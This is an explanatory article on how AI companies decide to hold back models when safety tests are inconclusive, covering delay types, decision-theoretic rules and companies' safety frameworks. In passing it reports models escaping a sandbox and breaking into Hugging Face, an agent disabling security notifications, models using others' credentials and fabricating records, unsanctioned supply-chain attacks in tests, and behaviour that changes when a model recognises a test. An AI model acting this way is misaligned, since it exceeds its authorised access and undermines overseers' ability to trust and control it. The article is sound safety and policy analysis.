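# Holding back an AI model when the safety evidence is inconclusive: how the decision rules have worked

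## What it means to hold back an AI model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for keeping to what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model also gave up less easily on hard tasks than earlier models, so it was more useful as well as less trustworthy, and OpenAI had to choose between releasing it, limiting it, waiting and dropping it.

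A release hold is a decision not to release a finished or nearly finished product on the planned date because of doubts about its safety. AI companies often have to make that decision when the evidence is inconclusive, meaning that the test results are consistent with both acceptable and unacceptable risk. The model's stage of development determines what they can still hold back.

### From training to release

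In pretraining, a language model learns patterns from large amounts of text by predicting what comes next. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, giving the model tasks and rewarding the results it wants. This is an imperfect way to teach good conduct. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) pointed out that a model can score well without behaving as the researchers intended if the score fails to capture what they wanted.

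Next the developer's own staff begin to use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of 18 November 2026, treats this "internal deployment" as a separate phase between research and external deployment (release to customers). According to a Chinese summary of the statement, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the danger grows in this phase because employees can give the model access to the wider internet and to the company's chat system, code and infrastructure.

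Safety testing can happen at several points in a model's development. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of bad behaviour from step to step during reinforcement learning, watching what the model does for staff, and running fixed sets of test tasks on each generation. Any of these can give the developer a reason to stop. The developer can delay pretraining, halt reinforcement learning, or withhold the model from its own employees or from the public.

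Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants legal checks at most of these points. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, his proposal would require companies to assess the risks of a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its generation) before training it and before using it internally, and would let regulators block either step as well as the commercial release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already has a version of this idea, with one threshold that holds back deployment and a higher one that requires safeguards during development.

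The early stopping points matter because a model can do damage before any customer has it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content. A hold on release would not have prevented the break-in. In an interview for Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the incident to a new aircraft falling during a test flight on people who were never passengers.

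### Five ways of holding back

Reporters disagreed about what OpenAI had done with GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) called it a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, and Gangwar (2026) called it a cancellation in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* used "pauses" in the headline and "scrapped" in the first sentence. The timing added to the confusion, because a few days earlier OpenAI had made a separate decision about a different model, when it stopped training its most capable models after an agent got round its network limits.

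Delaying training means starting or resuming a training stage later than planned. Anthropic did this when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of Amodei's essay that gives two main reasons: to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it operates) and to improve its alignment. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the decision. Pretraining had not begun, though the headline of *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) might suggest that the model was already finished. A company can also pause later in training. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported that in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for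 two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

Limiting internal use means restricting what a company's own people may do with a model that already works. OpenAI disclosed in July that it had paused internal access to an unreleased model. Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones, a rule Gangwar mentions alongside the training delay. Customers would not notice either measure unless the company told them.

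Delaying release gives the same model a later date. The company still intends to ship that version once it has resolved the doubt.

Restricting release means giving the model only to some users, or giving it to everyone with certain capabilities switched off. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. It promised access to a larger approved group over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In a staged release, each step depends on what the previous one showed, but the plan as CNA reported it was only a timetable.

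Cancelling a release ends the plan for one version of a model, but work on that model can continue. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to train the base of GPT-6.1 Astra further with reinforcement learning and to build new GPT-6 models from it. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) treated the earlier version as scrapped, whereas Exame read OpenAI's November statement as describing a postponement to give the company more time to meet its own criteria. Both readings are defensible, because OpenAI dropped the version number and release date but much of the work behind them probably reached customers anyway.

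### Misuse and misalignment

Two worries can lead to any of these actions. The first is misuse, which is harm by people who want the model's help with something dangerous. In September 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an actor linked to Iran who tried to get targeting recommendations for US naval forces from its model Claude, according to CBS News. This worry grows as models become more capable. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it placed GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1, at the Critical level for cybersecurity because the model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

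Misalignment means that the model acts against the intentions of its developers or users, which can happen even when nobody intends harm. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent interpreted the instruction as covering security notifications too and disabled them.

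Misuse and misalignment call for different remedies. A company can limit misuse by choosing its customers, which is why a restricted release suited GPT-6 Cyber. Vetting customers does much less against misalignment, since even an honest customer gets the misbehaving model. Taking away some of the model's tools or watching it closely helps more. Anthropic told the news site Axios, as Exame reported, that even keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risks.

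When testers assess misuse, they check whether the model *can* do a dangerous thing, and one clear success shows that it can. A handful of successes or failures tells them little about misalignment, because there they need to know whether the model *will* do it, how often and under what conditions.

### Why alignment tests can be inconclusive

Testers cannot put a model into every situation it will meet, so they rely on samples that are small compared with the use that follows. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions once in a thousand tasks. It has about a three in four chance of completing 300 independent test runs without overstepping. If customers then give it 100,000 tasks a day, it will overstep about a hundred times a day. A clean record over 300 runs shows only that the true rate is probably below one per cent, and even that assumes the test tasks resemble the real ones.

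Safety tests often do not show how a model will behave in ordinary use. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports how GPT-6 Astra performed in simulated cybersecurity exercises run before its release by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In 29.2 per cent of attempts, the model completed an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain, the shared code that other programs rely on. The figure was 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. However, AISI had used a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's standard safeguards were absent, and awareness of the simulation may have influenced some of the behaviour. AISI still counted the actions as failures to follow instructions, which was reasonable because in some runs the model had been told explicitly that its targets were out of bounds. But the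 percentages do not show how often a paying customer would see such behaviour with the safeguards on.

Researchers worry more about models recognising tests as models improve, because a setting that fooled one generation may look obviously fake to the next. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is meant to detect respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being watched. A test can therefore exaggerate the danger as well as hide it, and the tester does not know in advance which way to correct the result. In the same study, models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so such tests are fairly good for ranking models but much weaker for establishing that any one of them is safe enough to release.

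OpenAI supplements fixed tests with two other methods. First, it monitors models as they work. This gives realistic evidence, but rare failures may take a long time to appear, monitors miss some of them, and safeguards that block a bad action also prevent anyone from seeing what the model would have done next. Second, it uses other AI agents to search for conditions under which a model misbehaves. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. Finding a failure this way proves that it is possible but gives little evidence of how common it will be.

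Even with perfect measurements, someone would still have to decide what rate is low enough, and the industry has no agreed threshold. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the time of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), each describing its own approach to managing catastrophic risk. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" at OpenAI, but the statement that CBS News printed gave no number. Jain also described a trade-off in which a model that stays strictly within its instructions may give up too soon. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders called for common standards, arguing that companies should not have to set them alone and without comparable benchmarks, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They suggested using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts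 text, so it tracks capability and would not by itself show whether a model behaves well. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

People with access to the same models disagree. Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Inc. Russia's summary of those interviews, some researchers expect technical solutions to keep new generations of models under control, while others fear that the models will learn to deceive the specialists who check them. Outsiders cannot judge who is right because the companies do not disclose the characteristics of unreleased models.

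### The terms of the decision

Suppose an assistant that reads and answers a firm's e-mail sends one unauthorised message in 200 trials. Whether it is released may depend entirely on who bears the burden of proof. One such message would hardly be enough for those who want to wait to show that the assistant is dangerous, but it would be enough to hold the assistant back if those who want to release it had to show that it is safe. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November puts the burden on the developer, who would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

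Either rule can lead to a wrong decision. If the reviewers clear the assistant and it then forwards confidential contracts to strangers, they have made a false pass, meaning they approved an unsafe system. They have raised a false alarm if they stop the assistant over the stray message and later learn that the test instructions were ambiguous and that the assistant would have caused no trouble in ordinary use.

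A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the e-mail assistant, the argument might be that staff can use it in-house because it cannot send mail outside the firm and a person approves every deletion, with the network settings and logs as evidence. The same argument would not cover customers whose assistants can e-mail anyone. Other safety-critical industries routinely use such documents. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and described full safety cases as something it is still working towards.

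Exit criteria are the conditions, stated in advance, under which a hold ends. "We release the assistant after 2,000 fresh trials without an unauthorised message" is an exit criterion, because anyone with the results can check it. OpenAI's promise in September to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which Beaumont quoted, is much looser, because it doesn't specify the safeguards and lets the company decide when it is confident. OpenAI did resume, after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg. Cutting off access would have been a good criterion if the company had announced it beforehand. Anthropic's training delay has a date but is similarly open, since Amodei has said that it could run past January if progress on safety and security does not satisfy the company, as Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until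 2027?* reported.

### What a delay costs

A delay can lose the company customers and its technical lead, especially if rivals keep releasing. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The extra safeguards also cost money, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* put the additional computing during development at 20 per cent. Users wait longer for better tools, sometimes including tools that would help protect them. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. Those researchers had the model in-house, so a release hold might not have stopped them, but it would have kept security teams elsewhere from using the model to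 check their own software while attackers kept looking for flaws.

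## Weighing release against delay when the evidence is inconclusive

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unsafe model would do and how likely the model is to be unsafe. The usual way to combine the two is to weight the value of each outcome by its probability. Let V be the value of releasing a model that turns out to be safe, L the loss from releasing one that turns out to be unsafe, and p the probability that the model is unsafe. V and L cover everyone affected, including people who never use the model. Never releasing the model counts as zero.

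Releasing is then worth (1 − p)V − pL on average, which is more than zero when p is below V/(V + L). This fraction is the release threshold, the probability of an unsafe model below which releasing is better than never releasing. If L equals V, the threshold is 50 per cent. If L is ten times V, it is about 9.1 per cent.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a safe release is worth 100 and an unsafe one loses 1,000, so releasing has a positive expected value only if the probability that the model is unsafe is below 9.1 per cent. The company can also delay the release to run one more test. The delay loses 10, and the test fails 80 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. The company releases the model if it passes and drops it if it fails.

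Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is unsafe. Releasing it now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. If the company tests first, there is an 85.5 per cent chance that the model is safe and passes, which adds 85.5, and a 1 per cent chance that it is unsafe and passes anyway, which subtracts 10. The delay subtracts another 10, so testing first is worth 65.5.

| Probability that the model is unsafe | Release now | Test first | Never release |
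|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78 | 74.2 | 0 |
| 5% | 45 | 65.5 | 0 |
| 20% | −120 | 22 | 0 |

Testing first is best when p lies between about 2.5 and 27.6 per cent. Below that range, the test costs more than it saves. Above it, the company does better to drop the model without testing it, because too few safe models would pass the test to make up for its cost and for the unsafe models it misses.

Two experts can therefore agree on the benefits, the losses and the quality of the test and still recommend different actions. One who puts p at 2 per cent wants to release now, while one who puts it at 20 per cent wants to test first and, if no test were available, would drop the model. Inconclusive results can easily fit both estimates. A company that can't tell which expert to believe has good reason to test, because testing leaves it 3.8 worse off than releasing if the lower estimate is right, while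 releasing leaves it 142 worse off than testing if the higher one is right.

That conclusion depends on having a good test. If the model often recognises tests and behaves better in them, the test might catch only 40 per cent of unsafe models. If the model has a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe, testing first is then worth 45.5, barely more than releasing now. If the chance is 20 per cent, testing first is worth −58, and the company should drop the model.

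Disagreement about the inputs does not always change the decision. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of a frontier AI model when the company can give defenders access before attackers. It takes its estimates from a panel of experts simulated with language models, and uses random sampling to test how the panel's disagreement affects the release decision. Early access for defenders remained the best choice across the full range of costs examined. Real experts might disagree more widely than simulated ones, but the method is useful for showing which disagreements matter to the decision.

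### What a delay has to bring

A test is useful only if one of its results would change what the company does. If p is 1 per cent in the example, a failed test raises it to about 7.5 per cent, which is still below the threshold. The company would release the model whatever the result, so the 10 it spent on the test would be wasted.

The value of information is how much learning something before a decision improves the outcome on average. If the chance of losing 1,000 is 5 per cent, a perfect test would be worth 50, because it would remove that risk. The imperfect test is worth 30.5, about three times its cost. At 2 per cent it is worth only 6.2, which doesn't cover its cost. A perfect test would be worth most, about 91, at the release threshold, where releasing the model and dropping it are equally good choices for the company. Further testing is therefore most valuable when the existing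 evidence favours neither choice.

A delay can also be worthwhile if the company uses it to repair the model. In the example, a company that would otherwise release benefits from delaying if the repair lowers p by more than about 0.9 percentage points. If it waits and then releases the same model without having learned anything, it loses 10.

Companies often justify a delay by saying that safety research needs time. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that extra time helps only as far as research turns it into protection, and that nobody has measured how productively it does so. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models how this productivity affects the best time to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He assumes that people keep dying of ordinary causes until the launch, and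 that the superintelligence could then prevent most of those deaths. The best wait is longest when safety improves slowly but still fast enough to be worth waiting for. A short wait removes most of the danger if safety improves very fast, while waiting achieves little if it improves very slowly, so earlier launch is usually better in that case. The exception is when the initial risk is very high and safety barely improves, when his model favors never launching. Even a serious danger therefore justifies a delay only if someone expects the danger to shrink during it.

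Waiting is also only one way to learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, as more becomes known about a technology over time, from learning by doing, as people use or develop it on a larger scale. Learning by doing may reveal problems that no laboratory test would have found, but it exposes people to them. Waiting avoids that exposure but postpones the benefits. Some side effects appear only after a technology has been in use for long enough, so finding them takes both scale and time. A staged release combines both kinds of learning if the company leaves enough time between steps to see each one's effects.

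### Whose losses count

The threshold of 9.1 per cent is based on the whole loss of 1,000, whoever suffers it. A company might bear only part of that loss, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation, while other people bear the rest. If the company's share is 30 per cent, it would lose 300, and its threshold rises to 100/(100 + 300), or 25 per cent. At p = 20 per cent, releasing the model immediately would produce an average gain of 20 for the company and an average loss of 120 for everyone combined.

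The same gap weakens the company's reason to test. When p is 5 per cent, testing first is worth 65.5 to everyone together, compared with 45 for releasing now. But the company gets 80 from releasing now and 72.5 from testing, so it skips the test. It would start testing only once p reached 8 per cent, against about 2.5 per cent if it counted all the losses. Competition can widen this difference by increasing what the company loses from a delay.

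These figures assume that the company keeps the whole benefit of a safe release. If customers received 70 per cent of it, the company would stand to gain 30 from a safe release and lose 300 from a harmful one, and its threshold would fall back to 9.1 per cent. The threshold rises above that level only if the company receives a larger share of the benefits than of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both a firm that escapes some of the harm and one that captures an outsized part of the gains. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models open-weight releases, in which anyone can download the weights, and describes a laboratory's aim as profit minus whatever share of the harm it counts as its own. The 30 per cent used here is an invented value for that share. Legal liability could raise it, but no fine can make a company pay more than everything it owns.

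Safety improvements can backfire when private and social thresholds differ. Suppose no further test is available and a new technique lowers p from 30 to 15 per cent. The company with a threshold of 25 per cent would have held the model back at 30 per cent, but it releases the model at 15. That is still above the social threshold, so the release loses 65 on average, while holding back would have lost nothing. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* calls this a risk compensation effect. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. In that model, a developer should keep waiting as long as the chance of a successful launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the yearly risk to survival from other dangers. If the launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year and humanity otherwise faces a 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction, the highest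 launch risk worth accepting is about 1 per cent. A government that cares mainly about its own survival, and puts the yearly threat to it at 1 per cent, would accept about 9 per cent.

### Irreversible releases

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, it cannot recall other people's copies. The economics of irreversible decisions began with a similar problem in conservation, where a developer can build on wild land later but cannot restore it after building.

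*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, 1974) concluded that an efficient policy in such cases generally involves some restriction of the activity. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version. A decision maker can develop a piece of land now, or preserve it and choose again later, once the future benefits are known. B(0) is the later benefit of preserved land and B(1) is that of developed land, both uncertain today. Someone who preserves the land now can choose the better use after learning which it is, and so expects E[max{B(0), B(1)}], the average of the better outcome in each case. Someone who ignores the chance to learn compares the two averages today and expects only max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}.

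Preservation is worth at least as much in a calculation that allows for learning before the decision as in one that uses only today's averages, and the difference is called option value. Developing now has the same value in both calculations because it leaves no choice for later. A decision maker who works only with today's averages therefore undervalues preservation. In the release example at p = 5 per cent, a company that will learn the truth before it decides can expect 95, since it releases only safe models, whereas one that decides on today's averages can expect 45. The option value is 50, the same as the value of the perfect test. Fisher explains that the two are equal because postponing has value only if the decision maker expects to learn something, which is useful only while the decision is still open.

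Now suppose the company keeps the model on its own servers, where it would notice a serious fault early and could limit the loss to 200 by withdrawing the model. The threshold rises from 9.1 to 33.3 per cent. At p = 5 per cent, releasing now is worth 85 and testing first is worth 73.5, so the company would skip the test. It should still run that test before publishing the same model's weights. Withdrawal does not undo all harm, however. Switching off the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face could not have reversed the break-in.

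The argument for waiting has limits. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, names three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. It also notes that both costs and benefits can be irreversible. A security flaw that attackers exploit during a delay may do damage that a later release cannot repair. The theory gives a less certain answer when the decision is a matter of degree, such as how many users to include in the first group. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that irreversibility favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, but may not when people are unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

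Withholding a model delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. Commey compares well-equipped attackers, who may steal weights or use a rival's model, with ordinary defenders, who often can't. In his baseline, which uses assumed rather than measured rates, attackers need an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and defenders need 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, an attacker would have found one with about 61 per cent probability, and a defender with about 50 per cent. An open release would therefore add more to the defender's expected capability than to the attacker's. But it would also give the model to less skilled attackers who had no substitute, and Commey finds that this, or the harm from being unable to recall the weights, can make restriction the better choice. Each of the four policies he compares, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights,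 comes out best under some assumptions.

One of those policies is to give the model to selected defenders first, but this helps only if they put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. A restricted release can therefore be better than both a full release and a hold if the defenders can act quickly.

### Four rules for doubtful cases

The reasoning so far has followed one rule, which is to choose the action with the highest expected value. Critics object that this rule requires numbers nobody has and can then justify enormous risks. In his simplest calculation, for example, Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful launch of superintelligence. A launch then puts 40 years at stake to gain another 1,360, so V/(V + L) is 1,360/1,400, and launching raises life expectancy as long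 as the probability that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. This result depends heavily on counting only people who already exist, because including the lives of future generations would make L far larger.

The calculation also compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best choice in his model is often a delay, usually of less than ten years. Defenders of expected value can answer that it makes such assumptions visible, and that rough estimates are often enough to reach a decision. In the invented example, experts whose estimates are 5 and 20 per cent both recommend the test. People may also want to give disasters extra weight. Sunstein (2003) notes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that most people would accept a certain loss of $20 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. A larger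 L can account for that preference in the expected-value calculation.

The worst-case rule, or maximin, needs no probabilities. The company picks the option whose worst result is least bad. In the example, releasing could lose 1,000, and testing first could lose 1,010 if an unsafe model passes, so the company never releases. It would make the same choice if the chance of harm were one in a million, and only a perfect test could change that. This is a serious defect in a rule for releasing products, because any product could conceivably do great harm.

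In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel recounts how the philosopher Stephen Gardiner answers this by limiting the rule to special circumstances. It applies only when nothing is known about the probabilities, the precaution is certain to prevent catastrophe and requires giving up very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Steel replies that such cases are easy and that other rules would usually lead to the same decision, so the restricted version helps little with hard cases. AI companies with inconclusive test results are rarely in this position, because a long delay means giving up a lot and testers usually know something about the probabilities.

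Rules that guard against the worst case can disagree. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available result is smallest. On Bostrom's figures, a failed launch loses 40 years compared with not launching, and holding back a safe system loses 1,360. Minimax regret therefore favours launching, while maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes, favours not launching.

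The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo apply worst-case reasoning more narrowly, to what a regulator does not know about a firm, such as what the firm will learn and how much of the harm it ignores. They show that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how fast the firm may expand the technology and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a related conclusion for research. It recommends a fixed tax up to a hard limit and shows that rules without a worst-case guarantee can perform extremely badly. This approach still uses probabilities for the danger itself, so it does not rule out every release, as maximin does.

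Under a fixed risk limit, a company may release a model only if its estimated risk is below a number set beforehand. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed such a limit for frontier companies, for example a 1 per cent existential risk (a risk to humanity's survival or future) per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. A single company that stayed exactly at that limit would create a risk of about 11 per cent over a year. The greater difficulty is that someone has to choose the limit without knowing how much delay it will require.

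Gan works through that difficulty using the group's estimates. His model covers 18 months of development at full speed and allows at most 12 months of delay because a rival might catch up. Without protections, the final system's risk would be about 57 times the limit, so safety research would have to halve it nearly six times. This would take about 17 months if the developer put all its computing power into safety research, which leaves time to develop the system within the 30 months available. But if safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, the developer could not meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

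Still, people can hold a company to a fixed limit, and a manager under pressure cannot lower it just by deciding that this month's product is especially valuable. Gan's result shows that whoever sets the limit should also say what happens if meeting it takes too long. In one of his scenarios, a developer that spends time on safety research before resuming development cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent, but gives up 13 per cent of the value of its services to customers over five years. Those figures come from the forecasters' judgements, so they illustrate the trade-off rather than predict it.

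"Hold unless shown safe" puts the burden of proof on those who want to release a model. It resembles the strong form of the precautionary principle, which has many versions in environmental law. In the weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998, by a group that included scientists, officials and activists, also placed the burden of proof on those proposing a risky activity.

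Sunstein accepts the weak form but argues that the strong one "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because precautions create dangers too. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who may die without them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Similarly, releasing GPT-6 Cyber could help attackers, and holding it back could deprive defenders of its help. If any possible harm is enough to forbid an action, a company is allowed neither to release such a model nor to hold it back.

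Steel thinks the principle can survive this objection, but he rejects several of the usual defences. Requiring a minimum of evidence before the principle applies does not help when the danger of the precaution also meets that minimum. Looking only at the danger that prompted the decision does not help either, because the precaution's own danger remains. He finds proportionality, or matching the precaution to the size of the risk, more promising, though he says it needs further development. Sunstein suggests something similar for the weak form: slight evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation. An AI company might then respond to a doubtful test result by testing again or restricting the release before it resorted to cancellation.

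As Sunstein also observes, the effect of a burden of proof depends on what the party carrying it has to show. If the model in the example starts at p = 20 per cent and passes the test, the probability that it is unsafe falls to about 5.3 per cent. A company that had to show a risk below 1 per cent would hold the model, and one that had to show a risk below the 9.1 per cent threshold would release it. A company that had to show zero risk could never release anything, because even a very good test misses some unsafe models. With the standard set at the threshold, the burden of proof leads to the same decision as expected value whenever the company has a credible estimate of p. Without a credible estimate, the rules differ, because the expected-value rule requires the company to use its best guess, while "hold unless shown safe" requires it to hold the model.

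## What the companies' written rules say when tests are inconclusive

AI companies' safety policies apply different rules depending on what is uncertain. If a company is unsure whether its safeguards work, the policies generally put the burden of proof on those who want to release the model. If it is unsure what the model can do, some policies require it to assume the worst, while others leave the matter to judgement. The policies give the least guidance when the company is unsure whether the model will behave well.

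METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compared three early policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three had conditions for halting development or deployment if the developer's safeguards could not manage the risk. A hold therefore normally requires finding both that the model has reached a dangerous level of ability and that the safeguards are too weak for it.

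### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets capability thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. A model reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

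OpenAI's own staff supply most of the evidence. They run automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have reached the capability. They test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, give it the best tools available, and treat the result as a lower limit, because users may later find ways to improve its performance. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outsiders. If the deep dive also fails to settle the question, the framework provides no further step, and the committee has to rely on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment".

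The framework is stricter about safeguards. Staff must list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each with protections, report how well those protections work and estimate the remaining risk. The committee recommends deployment if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient. Otherwise it can request more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions. Doubt therefore counts against releasing the model as planned. But the framework sets no numerical threshold for sufficient safeguards, and the committee must keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which favours a restricted release over a hold.

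### Anthropic's two approaches

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) went further on uncertain capabilities. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It grouped these measures into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards, which became stricter as models became more dangerous. To keep a new model under its existing standard, the company had to show that the model was well short of the next threshold. If it could not, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold and then check that the model did not need an even higher standard.

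Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. The thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than the company had expected (quoted in AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*). Anthropic (2026) gave the example of biology. Its models passed most of the tests that were easy to run, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

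Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, covers the ASLs only in an appendix. The policy now relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out safety goals, and on Risk Reports, which assess the danger from the company's models and sometimes go to outside reviewers. A Risk Report can describe uncertainty more fully than a verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold. But this approach makes it harder for outsiders to predict which result would stop a release.

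### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level, so that its tests give a warning before a model reaches that level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company's governance bodies must review and approve a response plan, according to the passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*. Under the September 2025 version of the policy, a model that has reached a dangerous level can go on general release only after those bodies accept a safety case for it. Results can still be inconclusive when a model is close to the alert threshold, but a mistake there is less dangerous because the model is still some distance below the dangerous level.

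Under its February 2025 policy, Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe, and it would stop developing one that uniquely enabled a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. The first rule dealt with models that had only part of the dangerous ability, which is a different problem from having incomplete evidence about what a model can do. The August 2025 policy of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a measurable limit by requiring a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons.

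| Policy | What triggers a hold | Evidence, and who supplies it | If tests neither confirm nor rule out the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: insufficient safeguards stop release. Critical: development stops until a standard for safeguards exists | Company reports on capabilities and safeguards; outside tests where the company thinks them warranted | More study, then judgement |
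| Anthropic, May 2025 | Safeguards for the model's level are not in place | Company must show that the model is well short of the threshold | Treat the threshold as crossed |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Company's overall view of the risk | Company's Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases | Explain the doubt in the Risk Report |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No accepted safety case for a level the model has reached | Company's tests and safety case | Act early, at the alert threshold |
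| Meta, February 2025 | Significant help towards a catastrophe stops release; uniquely enabling one stops development | Company's assessment | Company judges which level fits |
| xAI, August 2025 | Measured rate is above the limit | Company's test scores | The measured rate decides |

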